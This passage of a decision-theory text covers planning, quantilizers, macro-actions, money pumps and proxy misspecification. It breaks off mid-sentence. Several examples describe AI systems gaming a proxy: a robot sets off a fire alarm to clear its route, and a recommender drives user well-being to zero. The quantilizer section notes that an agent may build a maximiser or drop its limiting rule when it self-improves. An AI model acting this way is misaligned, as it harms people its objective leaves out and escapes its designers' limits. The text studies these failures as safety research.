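A plan that says what to do for the rest of the agent's existence leaves no room for extra jobs. Pollock calls these universal plans, and they resemble the plan for life that Savage found ridiculous. Any two of them differ at some point, so they all compete, and comparing their expected utilities seems reasonable. But Pollock objects that no real agent could find the best one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings faces 2^300 possible situations, or about 10^90, and finding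 the best universal plan means finding the best action for each. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the universe contains 10^78 elementary particles.

Pollock argues that a theory of rationality should explain how a real agent ought to decide, so it cannot require the impossible. He therefore rejects the reply that an ideally rational agent would still find the best universal plan and that real agents are just not fully rational. He also denies that Markov decision processes avoid the problem. If we model the whole world as a single process, its solution is a universal plan, and if we model only a small part, the best policy for that part may not belong to the best policy for a larger part.

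The figure of 10^90 is less decisive than it looks, because an agent doesn't have to store its plan as a list. Pollock allows that general rules could cover many situations at once, but he thinks it preposterous that they would be enough. Yet a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands prescribes an action in far more than 10^90 situations. Such a network is a universal plan in form, though nobody could show that it is the best one. Pollock's better argument for his conclusion is that reasoning about a complex environment may never finish. An agent has to act at some point, and it cannot know then whether more thought would have produced a better plan.

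### Where plans can still be compared

Pollock accepts that optimising makes sense in some restricted problems. The problem must be fixed from the start, and either plans for different goals must not affect each other, or the time horizon must be short and the possible actions few. The delivery robot's single trip meets these conditions. So does the office robot's shift if it has time only for the deliveries and the two extra jobs. There are then 16 combinations of jobs, and the best is worth 19.

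Even an endless list of plans need not be a serious problem if utilities have an upper limit. Longer and longer plans can then keep increasing in value, but only towards a ceiling, and some plan comes within one point of it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) mentions a standard relaxation of this kind, called epsilon-optimality, which requires only that a policy be close enough to the optimum. But the agent may not know where the ceiling is, and so may not know how close it has come.

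A common baseline also helps. If we hold the other jobs fixed, office 1 is better than office 2 by 2 points, however many jobs are on the list. Pollock's example therefore works only because it compares plans that cover different amounts of the day. But a common baseline is enough to choose an office only when the jobs are independent. Suppose the charger is next to office 2, so that recharging is worth 3 points more after a delivery there. Office 2 is then better by 16 to 15 if the robot is going to recharge, and office 1 is better if it isn't, so we can't choose an office until we know the rest of the robot's plans.

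### Improving the master plan

Pollock builds his alternative, locally global planning, around this dependence. An agent makes small plans for particular goals and merges the ones it adopts into a single master plan, M. A change C may add several small plans, delete several or do both. The agent should make the change if

$$EU(M\,\Delta\,C)-EU(M)>0$$

where M Δ C is the master plan after the change. The expected utilities here allow for steps that the agent turns out to be unable to attempt, which are discussed in "Whether a whole plan can be chosen as one act".

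Pollock's *Plans And Decisions* (2005) describes decision-making as a process that has no precise target and does not end. The agent begins with an empty master plan and repeatedly looks for changes that improve it. When it has to act, it follows the master plan it has at that moment.

Pollock's rule resembles satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. A satisficing agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. With a threshold of 7 points, an office robot that first thinks of office 2, which is worth 8 points, will go there and stop looking. Under Pollock's rule, the robot may also adopt that plan, because 8 points are better than none, but it has to switch if it later thinks of office 1.

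Satisficing is easier than finding the best plan because an agent can check whether a plan is good enough without looking at any others. Ortega and colleagues use this in an algorithm that draws candidate policies at random from a distribution reflecting what the agent already knows. It accepts or rejects each one by a random test that depends on the policy's utility and an aspiration level. When they tried it on a million policies, making the test stricter raised the utility of the accepted policy by smaller and smaller amounts, while the number of policies inspected kept growing. The number inspected depends on how rare good policies are, not on the total number of policies.

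Pollock's planner does not need a threshold, but its improvements can stall. Suppose the agent with the truck has adopted the plan to carry both loads at once, worth 70. Dropping that plan lowers the value to 0. Adding a separate trip for the gold gains nothing and lowers the value to 60. To reach 80, the agent must drop the current plan and add two others in the same step. The cyclist choosing tyres and tools had the same problem. Pollock's rule allows combined changes like this, but the agent still has to think of them.

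He admits that his account of how an agent would do so is speculative. Trying changes at random is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. He suggests that the agent should work backwards from its goals to make small plans, check whether they interfere with the master plan, and repair any interference. This should work if four assumptions usually hold: small plans made this way have positive expected utility, two merged plans are worth the sum of their separate values, feasible reasoning can find the mergers where that isn't so, and minor repairs can fix them. The truck example shows how demanding the last two assumptions are. Adding the gold trip should bring the total to 110 but brings it to 60, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. It then has to work out that a silver trip would make the overloaded trip unnecessary. The theory sets no limit on how far below the best available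 plan the agent might get stuck.

Locally global planning needs a utility function as much as maximising does. As long as the utility of a padded fall is unknown, the delivery robot can't tell whether adding pads to the short way is an improvement, and Pollock's rule doesn't cover that case.

An attribute missing from the utility function causes more trouble. A robot that starts with the long way and no pads will switch to the short way and then add the pads, since each change appears to improve the plan. If the function leaves out the people on the stairs, the robot ends up with the same wrong plan as a maximiser. More planning time makes the robot more likely to arrive at such a plan.

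### Choosing at random from the top

Taylor's remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. She calls this agent a quantilizer and presented it at a workshop in 2016. It needs a base distribution, γ, which gives a probability to each available action or plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests using the probability that a person would take each action.

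A q-quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and takes plans from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser. If several plans tie at the cut-off, the version of the rule in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

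Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning the amount by which the proxy utility function overstates its true utility, and suppose this is never negative. Each plan in the top group has its base probability divided by q, and every other plan has a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability for any plan, Q(a), is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over the plans gives

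$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution γ, even if nobody knows which plans have hidden costs. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility. To keep the guarantee for every possible cost function, a rule can never make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, because the whole cost might fall on that one plan. A quantilizer maximises expected proxy utility within this limit by raising the plans with the highest proxy utility to their maximum probability.

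Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, which the proxy scores at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100. All the scores are correct except the highest, which belongs to a disastrous plan with a true utility of −900.

| q | Plans in the top group | Average proxy utility | Chance of disaster | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 50.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 49.05 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 75.05 | 1 in 500 | 73.05 |
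| 0.1 | 100 | 95.05 | 1 in 100 | 85.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.55 | 1 in 10 | −0.45 |
| 0.001 (maximiser) | 1 | 100 | certain | −900 |

The maximiser always chooses the disaster, while the 0.1-quantilizer chooses it one time in 100 and still gains most of the benefit of optimising. A quantilizer uses only the plans' ranking, so it would be no more likely to choose the disaster if the proxy scored it at a million. The algorithm of Ortega and colleagues lacks this protection, because a plan's chance of acceptance depends on its utility, not just its rank.

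A penalty for unusual plans would not help in this example either, because all the plans are equally usual. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* makes the more general point that an agent maximising the proxy minus a penalty still tends to settle on one action, and that action could do unlimited hidden harm.

The table also shows the weakness that *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. Lowering q appears to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by 4.5 points but lowers the average true utility by 85.5. The best q here is about 0.14, but if the disaster subtracted 10,000 points instead of 1,000, it would be about 0.45. A designer who doesn't know the hidden cost can't calculate the best q, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that cost.

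### When the bound is not worth much

Quantilizing protects against errors that are rare and very large. The delivery robot's stairs problem is neither rare nor very large, since it takes 5 points off both of the short plans. Suppose the base distribution makes all four plans equally likely. A 0.5-quantilizer then chooses between the two short plans at random, for an average true utility of 76.8. Choosing among all four at random gives slightly more, 76.84, and the maximiser gets 78.

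The bound also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey considers the case where they can be arbitrarily good or bad, so a low average in the base distribution may result from large gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose half of the 1,000 plans have a hidden gain of 1,000 points and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. Imitation breaks even on the hidden effects on average, but if the top 100 plans all have hidden losses, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 1,000 points every time. The bound on losses still holds, but it allows an average loss of up to 5,000 points. Carey concludes that only imitation has any guarantee in such cases. If the hidden losses have a known upper limit, maximising also has a guarantee and can be the better choice.

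Carey thinks that a fully autonomous agent with a general task probably faces effects of both kinds, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees. Quantilizing seems better suited to narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the person already habitually avoids the dangers missing from the utility function. Carey wrote that it was still unclear whether any important task is like this.

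### Where the base distribution comes from

A base distribution taken from human behaviour gives low probability to strange shortcuts. In MIRI's example, an AI system meant to reduce cancer could do so by giving people another fatal illness. People would almost never choose this, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either. But the same distribution also makes a quantilizer less likely to choose good plans that people rarely think of. It can never choose a plan with a base probability of zero, so if the designer of the delivery robot forgot to include plans that use the lift, a quantilizer will not find them.

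A language model's normal answers can serve as the base distribution. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used. The chosen answer must be among the N samples, so no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is the same kind of bound as a quantilizer's, with N in place of 1/q. In the example with 1,000 plans, best-of-10 chooses the disaster about 1% of the time, like the 0.1-quantilizer, but its average score is lower, at about 91.

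This makes large values of N look unattractive. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a simplified case in which the true quality of the answers follows a normal distribution. Even if answers were selected by their true quality, the best of N would exceed the average by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The actual gain would be about 1.5 standard deviations for ten answers and 3.2 for a thousand. Going from ten answers to a thousand therefore roughly doubles the possible gain but makes the limit on hidden harm 100 times as high. The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means choosing answers by a cautious estimate of their reward.

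Training a model to behave like a quantilizer from the start is harder. Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem in a comment that compares quantilizers with risk-averse AIs. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* instead proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less as they acquire more. Such a system would still maximise expected utility, but it would prefer a certain 40 dollars to an even chance of 100 dollars.

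*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) comes close to a method for language models. It scores each answer by its quantile, R, which is the share of a reference model's answers that have a lower reward. In theory, training of this kind ends with each answer's probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by

$$e^{R/\beta}$$

where β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Since R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the reference model, no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely, and the cost bound holds with β in place of q. With β at 0.01, only answers in about the top 5% become more likely. This calculation applies to the theoretical end point, which real training may not reach. It also says nothing about whether the reference model is safe to begin with.

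The theorems on catastrophic proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) are another reason to be interested in such designs. The section "What it costs to leave something out of the utility function" covers these theorems.

### Handing over and repeating

A common objection to satisficing is that building a maximiser and letting it take over is a good way to reach a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely build a maximiser if the base distribution gives that action a low probability. But a distribution based on the behaviour of software engineers might not give it a low probability, because they often write optimising programs. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

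Repeated use weakens the bound even if the agent never changes. Suppose a robot makes twenty yes-or-no decisions, each an independent fair coin toss under the base distribution. Every complete plan then has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If the proxy scores each decision separately, a 0.5-quantilizer that takes the decisions one at a time always chooses the higher-scoring option, because that option is the top half. The robot therefore always follows the plan with the highest proxy score, as a maximiser would. If hidden harm also arises from each decision separately, the expected total is still at most twice that of the base distribution. But if the harm comes from one particular combination of decisions, its probability can rise by a factor of more than a million. A language-model agent that uses best-of-N at every step of a long task has the same problem.

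The robot can keep the original bound by quantilizing once, over whole plans, since no combination becomes more than twice as likely. But this gives up most of the benefit. If each better option is worth one point, deciding separately earns all 20 points and tossing coins earns an average of 10. Choosing at random from the top half of whole plans earns only about 11.8. A smaller q would earn more but would loosen the bound. The robot also has to make all twenty decisions before it starts, so it can't use anything it learns along the way.

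## Whether a whole plan can be chosen as one act

To see how much an agent can lose by deciding everything in advance, suppose the delivery robot can check whether the stairs are wet before it chooses a plan. They are wet on a quarter of its trips. The chance of an accident on the short way is 0.65 when the stairs are wet and 0.05 when they are dry, which averages to the 0.2 in the original model. The state of the stairs doesn't affect the long way.

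| Plan | Stairs wet | Stairs dry | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| short, pads | 56 | 92 | 83 |
| short, no pads | 36.95 | 95.15 | 80.6 |
| long, no pads | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| long, pads | 74.55 | 74.55 | 74.55 |

A robot that looks first should take the long way when the stairs are wet and the short way when they are dry, without pads in either case. This policy is worth 0.25 × 79.2 + 0.75 × 95.15, or about 91.2, so looking gains about 8.2 points. The short way with pads was the best plan before because it hedged against not knowing whether the stairs were wet, but it is not the best in either of the first two columns.

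Looking at the stairs also removes the need to ask the owner about w0, the utility of a padded fall on the short way. Once the robot has looked, pads are worth taking only if w0 is above about 70.7 on wet stairs or 98 on dry ones, and the designer has specified that it lies between 10 and 50. Asking about w0 was worth 0.42 points to a robot that couldn't look, whereas looking is worth between 5.2 and 10.6 points, depending on the true value of w0. An agent with a partly specified utility function may therefore gain more from investigating the world than from questioning its owner.

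*The Value of Information and Control*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, defines the value of such an observation as the value of the decision network with an arrow from the observation to the decision, minus its value without the arrow. A less reliable sensor could be worth at most this much. For the robot, a sensor that reports the state of the stairs correctly nine times out of ten is worth about 5.9 points.

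Sometimes the agent has to act in order to observe. In a fire-alarm example from Poole and Mackworth's *Sequential Decisions*, an agent may hear a report of people leaving a building and must decide whether to call the fire department. Calling subtracts 200 points, and failing to call when there is a fire subtracts 5,000. The agent can first check for smoke, which subtracts 20. The best policy is to check for smoke when there is a report and to call if there is smoke. Its expected utility is −22.6, against about −23.2 for the best policy that never checks. Checking only subtracts points if we judge it as a separate act, so the agent has to evaluate it together with the decision that follows.

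### Counting policies

We can still treat a whole plan as a single choice if the agent chooses among policies, which specify in advance what to do after each observation. In lecture slides, Boutilier (2002) compares policies with fixed sequences of actions in a decision tree with two steps and two actions at each. The tree has four fixed sequences but eight policies. Every fixed sequence is also a policy that ignores observations, so the best policy is always at least as good as the best fixed sequence.

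It does make the list much longer. The robot had four plans. With one yes-or-no observation it has 4² = 16 policies, because it can pair any plan for wet stairs with any plan for dry ones. In general, m plans and k possible observations give m^k policies. With n yes-or-no observations, k is 2^n, so even a single yes-or-no decision has

$$2^{2^n}$$

possible rules. When there are several decisions, the number of policies is the product of the numbers of rules for each. The fire-alarm example has 4 rules for checking and 256 for calling, which makes 1,024 policies. A delivery robot with five yes-or-no sensors would have 4³², or about 18 billion billion.

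The agent does not have to compare all the plans. The robot can find its best plan for wet stairs and its best plan for dry stairs separately, which requires calculating eight expected utilities. When there are several decisions in sequence, variable elimination starts with the last one. It finds the best choice for each thing the agent might know by then, replaces the decision with the values of those choices, and moves to the previous decision. The number of situations to consider still doubles with every relevant yes-or-no observation.

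*A Method for Planning Given Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Mansell, 2013) describes a planner that saves work by reusing plans. It makes a plan for the possible world with the most support, checks whether that plan would also work in the others, and makes new plans only where it wouldn't. It then merges the plans into a tree and can insert an observation wherever the branches divide. The plans for wet and dry stairs differ from the first move onward, so the robot should look at the stairs before it sets off.

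### Macro-actions that end with a new choice

Designers can also avoid specifying a whole policy by having the agent commit for a few steps at a time. In a Markov decision process, a macro-action may run for several steps, after which the agent observes its situation and chooses again. The usual formal version is the option, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) credits to Sutton and colleagues (1999). An option consists of the states in which it can start, an inner policy that picks the basic actions, and a probability of stopping in each state it reaches. "Go to the top of the stairs" could be an option for the delivery robot.

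*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of starting option o in state s as

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}r_{j+1}+\gamma^{k}V(s_k)\right]$$

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, which may be random, and r₁ to r_k are the rewards for those steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The option ends in state s_k, and V(s_k) is the value of continuing from there under the agent's policy for choosing options. If an option takes three steps, each with a reward of −1, and ends in a state worth 100, then with γ at 0.9 it is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9 = 70.19. V(s_k) includes the benefit of what the agent can see and decide at that point, which a plan fixed in advance would miss.

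*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) tests macro-actions on a simulated robot in a maze with 121 states and 11 rooms. Each macro-action was a policy for crossing or staying in one room. Adding these to the basic actions kept the best policy available but increased the time for each round of the calculation from 0.045 to 0.12 seconds. With only macro-actions allowed, the robot made decisions only at the boundaries between rooms, and a round took 0.019 seconds. The resulting policies were nearly optimal in this maze.

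They are not always so good, because the robot cannot change its mind in the middle of a room. If it is heading for one door and slips towards another that would serve equally well, it keeps trying to reach the original door. Hauskrecht and colleagues limit the possible loss with a theorem. Suppose the designer builds each macro-action from estimates of what the exits are worth, and every estimate is within ε of the truth. If every macro-action lasts at least τ steps, the value of the best policy made from them falls short of the true optimum by at most

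$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma^{\tau}}$$

When ε is 1 and γ is 0.95, the limit is 38 points for macro-actions that may end after one step and about 3 points for those that last at least ten. The theorem assumes that the designer already has good estimates for every exit, so it doesn't show that long commitments are better in general.

Preparing macro-actions takes time, so Hauskrecht and colleagues also tested whether reusing them when the goal moves saves enough time to justify preparing them. The table gives their averages over 25 randomly chosen goals. In this test, the macro-action method used basic actions only in the room that had changed.

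| Maze | Preparation | Time per goal, basic actions | Time per goal, macro-actions | Expected cost, basic actions | Expected cost, macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 states | 5.52 s | 1.22 s | 0.96 s | 5.96 | 6.01 |
| 66 states | 12.62 s | 2.61 s | 2.04 s | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| 121 states | 24.47 s | 5.94 s | 4.89 s | 9.96 | 10.72 |

After the preparation, each new goal took about a fifth less computing time, so it took 22 to 24 goals to recover the time spent preparing. But the routes were worse, by 1% in the smallest maze, 14% in the middle one and 8% in the largest.

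Designers of language-model agents face the same trade-off, since calling the model before every action is slow. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Act More, Decide Less*, trained models to issue several actions at once before looking at the result. In text-based simulations of a household and a laboratory, this improved success rates by 7.0% to 31.3% over the strongest alternative in each setting and reduced the number of decisions by up to 78.9%. With standard reinforcement learning alone, the models either went back to single actions or issued sequences so long that they failed more often, because a reward at the end of a task does not show where the model should have stopped to look. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model divide successful runs into subtasks and used the boundaries between them as training examples.

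Agents that commit to long sequences of actions also need a way to interrupt them. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a study in which agents that planned a whole task and revised the plan only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every step, and used a third to a half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined and involved data and software tools. In *ChunkAct* (2026), a robot mostly runs prepared sequences of actions, and a language model intervenes when they are inadequate. The success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than with a fixed script that ran the same sequences. In all these experiments the designers knew what counted as success, so the results provide little evidence about commitment under an incomplete utility function.

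### Steps the agent may be unable to take

We normally calculate a plan's expected utility by assuming that the agent will carry it out. Pollock argues that this is wrong even for single actions. An agent may try to do something and fail, like someone who tries to move a finger that turns out to be paralysed, or may be unable even to try. If someone shows you a wooden block, burns it to ash and asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. What you can try depends on your beliefs. If you wrongly thought the block had survived and that a switch would turn on paint sprayers around it, you could try by pressing the switch.

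Pollock therefore evaluates an action A by

$$EU(A)=P(\text{can try } A)\times\big[EV(\text{try } A\mid \text{can try } A)-EV(\text{nothing}\mid \text{can try } A)\big]$$

where EV is the ordinary expected value and "nothing" means taking none of the available actions. The subtraction matters. Suppose you will get 10 dollars whatever you do. Action A would bring another 10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it, while action B would certainly bring another 1. If we discount the totals, A is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B is worth 11, which is the wrong order. Discounting only the extra money gives 5 for A and 1 for B.

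The condition "can try" matters too, because being able to try is evidence about the world. In Pollock's example, a commander plans an attack using an aeroplane parked on an undefended airstrip. If the aeroplane is still there when the attack is due, the enemy's air force has probably suffered losses in earlier fighting, and the attack is more likely to succeed.

Pollock extends the formula to plans. An agent can try a simple sequence of steps if it can try the first one. Someone who boils water for tea and then finds the cupboard empty has tried to make tea, even though the plan stops there. What happens after a plan stops can matter more than how likely it is to stop. Suppose the delivery robot's pads are in a storeroom that is sometimes locked. If the robot goes on without them when the door is locked, and the wasted visit subtracts 1 point, planning to fetch the pads is worthwhile if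 the door is open more than about 29% of the time. If the robot instead stops at the locked door, with a utility of 0, the door has to be open more than 97% of the time for the plan to be worthwhile.

Poole (2013), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, assumes the opposite, that an agent can attempt any action at any time. If a robot tries to pick up a key that isn't there, the attempt has no effect. This assumption suits an agent that doesn't know whether an action is possible but is confident enough to attempt it. It also suits machines, since a program can nearly always send a command to a gripper. The two approaches give the same advice about the storeroom if Poole's model includes the locked door and what the robot does next. A designer who leaves those out will overrate the plan under either approach.

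### Steps the agent could take but won't

Pollock's analysis assumes that an agent that has adopted a plan will try each step if it can. Philosophers have long disagreed about what an agent should do when it would not try a later step that it could take. In a well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate has an invitation to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is worse than declining. Possibilists say he should accept, because that is the first step of the best plan open to him. Actualists say he should decline, because he would never write the review if he accepted.

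The robot could face a version of this if it has to decide whether to take its pads before it can see whether the stairs are wet. The best policy is to leave the pads behind and turn back if the stairs are wet, which is still worth 91.2 if we ignore the extra distance. But suppose a fault in the navigation software stops the robot from ever turning back. If it leaves the pads behind, it will then go the short way without them, which is worth 80.6, while taking them is worth 83. A possibilist would leave the pads and an actualist would take them.

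If the robot turns back from wet stairs with probability r, leaving the pads is worth 80.6 + 10.56r and taking them is worth 83 + 4.64r, so it should leave them when r is above about 0.41. The actualist's advice is better here because the robot can't repair its own navigation by deciding to. Possibilists object that an agent could use the same reasoning to excuse itself from anything it doesn't feel like doing later, which is a serious objection when the agent could still make itself follow through. For a designer, a later step belongs in the plan if the present decision controls it. Otherwise, the model should treat the step as an uncertain event.

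### Swapping one route for another

An agent with a single complete utility function usually has no reason to abandon its plan. Variable elimination finds the best later choices first, so when the agent reaches a later decision, the option in its policy is still the best available. Choosing the whole policy at once and choosing step by step give the same result, provided the agent foresaw its options correctly and its utility function hasn't changed.

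Choosing a whole plan as one act can fail when the utility function is only partly specified. Suppose a robot's owner cares about speed and quiet but hasn't settled how to trade one off against the other. The robot scores each route on both.

| Option | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A: the short way, past the offices | 10 | 4 |
| B: the long way | 4 | 10 |
| A-minus: start on the long way, then turn back and go the short way | 9 | 3 |

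A is better than A-minus on both scores, but the owner can't rank B against either of them. The robot is about to take A when it considers B instead. Since B is no worse, it may switch. A little way along, it considers turning back, which would now get it A-minus. B and A-minus are also unranked, so it may switch again. Dominance and E-admissibility both permit each switch when the robot applies them one step at a time, so it can end up with A-minus although it could have had A. If it tosses a coin whenever it has two permitted options, it ends up with A-minus one time in four.

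A robot that chooses among whole plans compares all three from the start. A dominates A-minus, so the robot may take the short way or the long way but may not plan to start on one and return to the other.

This is a small money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. Philosophers and economists have long used money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. The trades could continue if someone offered the robot B-minus, with scores of 3 and 9, in exchange for A-minus, and then an option with scores of 8 and 2 in exchange for B-minus. Each return to a version of A takes another point off both scores, and the robot may accept every trade. An agent that gave the two scores equal weight would not lose in this way, because it would value A and B at 7 each and refuse to exchange B for A-minus, which it would value at 6.

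The argument is weaker here than against an agent with circular preferences, because incomplete preferences only permit the trades, whereas the circular agent strictly prefers each one. But a designer still has reason to worry if the robot picks arbitrarily among permitted options, since it could make the whole series of trades anyway. A robot that reconsiders its route at every corner could waste time in the same way, even with no trader involved.

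### Keeping to the plan

The most direct reply is that the agent should choose a whole plan and then keep to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A robot that has decided on the long way stays on it and never reaches A-minus.

The objection is that the robot's preferences don't explain why it would carry on. When it considers turning back, B and A-minus are still unranked, and its earlier choice of plan hasn't changed the owner's values. Foreseeing the problem isn't enough either. If p is the probability that the robot will turn back after starting on the long way, then starting that way has expected scores of 4 + 5p for speed and 10 − 7p for quiet. This is worse than A on both only when p is at least 6/7. If the robot expects to toss a coin at the next corner, p is 1/2 and both expected scores are 6.5. That is still unranked against A, so the robot may set off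 anyway.

Something other than the preferences therefore has to keep the robot to its plan. A designer can make the long way a macro-action that the robot doesn't reconsider, but a robot that never reconsiders anything also loses the 8.2 points it gained by looking at the stairs. It is better to let the robot switch only when the new plan beats the rest of the current one on both scores. Every switch is then an improvement, so the robot can't cycle between plans.

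But if the robot applies this rule one step at a time, it can miss improvements that begin with a move that isn't itself an improvement. Suppose a lift at the start of the long way leads to a new route, A-plus, which scores 11 for speed and 5 for quiet. The robot can reach A-plus only by switching from A to B first. B is not better than A, so a robot that looks one step ahead stays with A. If it compares whole plans long enough to include both moves, it finds that A-plus is better than A and makes both.

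Another reply is that the agent can remember what it has turned down and take any permitted option that isn't worse than one of those. After exchanging A for B, the robot must refuse A-minus, because A was better on both scores. Thornley, whose proposal for the shutdown problem relies on incomplete preferences, has defended a rule of this kind. The rule works even when the offer of A-minus is a surprise, which a plan made in advance may not cover.

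Critics can object that the past shouldn't matter in this way. A is no longer available, so refusing A-minus because of it looks like refusing to sell a share because its price was once higher. Two robots could also face the same choice between B and A-minus and follow different rules, just because one could once have chosen A.

Defenders can point out that memory is already part of the standard method. Variable elimination for sequential decisions, as Poole and Mackworth present it, requires a no-forgetting agent, which remembers its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. A policy may therefore legitimately include the rule "stay on the long way if you gave up the short way to get here". The critic answers that under a complete utility function, the agent remembers its earlier decisions because they affect what is true now or help it interpret what it has seen. The memory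 of A serves neither purpose in the exchange of B for A-minus.

A further worry is that remembering will gradually make the preferences complete. It would if the robot treated each choice as a statement of its owner's values. If it takes the exchange of A for B to mean that quiet counts for at least as much as speed, it correctly refuses A-minus, which beats B only if speed gets more than 7/12 of the weight. But it also refuses a harmless option that scores 9.5 for speed and 4.2 for quiet, because that option beats B only if speed gets more than about 51% of the weight. The rule about options already turned down is weaker. It lets the robot take this option, because A scores only 4 for quiet and so isn't better on both counts. The owner's preferences can therefore stay incomplete without exposing the robot to the pump.

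So the money pump is a good argument against judging each step separately and forgetting the previous one, but it doesn't prove that every rational agent needs a complete utility function. To avoid the pump, an agent needs a reliable record of the options it has turned down. A robot that restarts halfway and loses this record, or a second robot that takes over the delivery without being told which routes the first robot turned down, may turn back to the short way and finish with A-minus.

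## What it costs to leave something out of the utility function

When the delivery robot's designer forgot about the people on the stairs, the owner lost only 1.2 points a trip. The same omission can do much more harm if the robot has more options. Suppose it can also set off the fire alarm, which empties the stairs and lowers the chance of an accident on the short way from 0.2 to 0.05. Under the written utility function, going that way without pads is then worth 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.15. This is better than any of the original plans, so the robot would empty the building every time it had something to deliver.

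### A proxy that covers only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission becomes harmful. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The robot receives a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

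The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the attributes at 100. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best state sets each of them at 5, for a total of 20.

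Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and diversity is hard too, so the designer uses revenue plus quality as the proxy. The table follows the system from an invented starting point and assumes that it raises revenue and quality together and lowers well-being and diversity together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
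| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 3.5 | 6.14 | 7 | 19.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and quality. But the proxy keeps rising after true utility has peaked, and by the end the designer is worse off than at the start. The final steps are especially harmful. Raising the proxy from 14 to 14.14 lowers true utility by 1.86 points.

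Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the robot had settled on a state in which diversity was above 0. Because C increases with diversity, lowering diversity slightly would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise revenue a little. The new state would be feasible, and its proxy utility would be higher, since the proxy rises with revenue and doesn't depend on diversity. So the robot could not have settled on the first state. The same argument works for any missing attribute.

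The proof assumes that the robot can always trade a little of one attribute for a little more of another. This is plausible for a screen with limited space, but less so for a delivery robot. Making the building's air worse would not get a parcel to the mail room any sooner, so a robot whose utility function leaves out air quality has no reason to spoil it. But more capable robots can find more of these trades. For example, the delivery robot can use the fire alarm to trade other people's time for a safer trip.

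### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. A simpler example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows what happens without such a limit. There are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. The constraint is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The best state sets happiness and beauty at about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone and neither attribute can fall below 0, happiness rises to 4.25 and beauty falls to 0, so the total is 4.25. If beauty can fall as low as −100, happiness rises only to 4.32, but the total falls to about −95.7. The agent gives up 100 points of beauty for an extra 0.07 points of happiness because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

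Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result about such cases. It depends on whether the set

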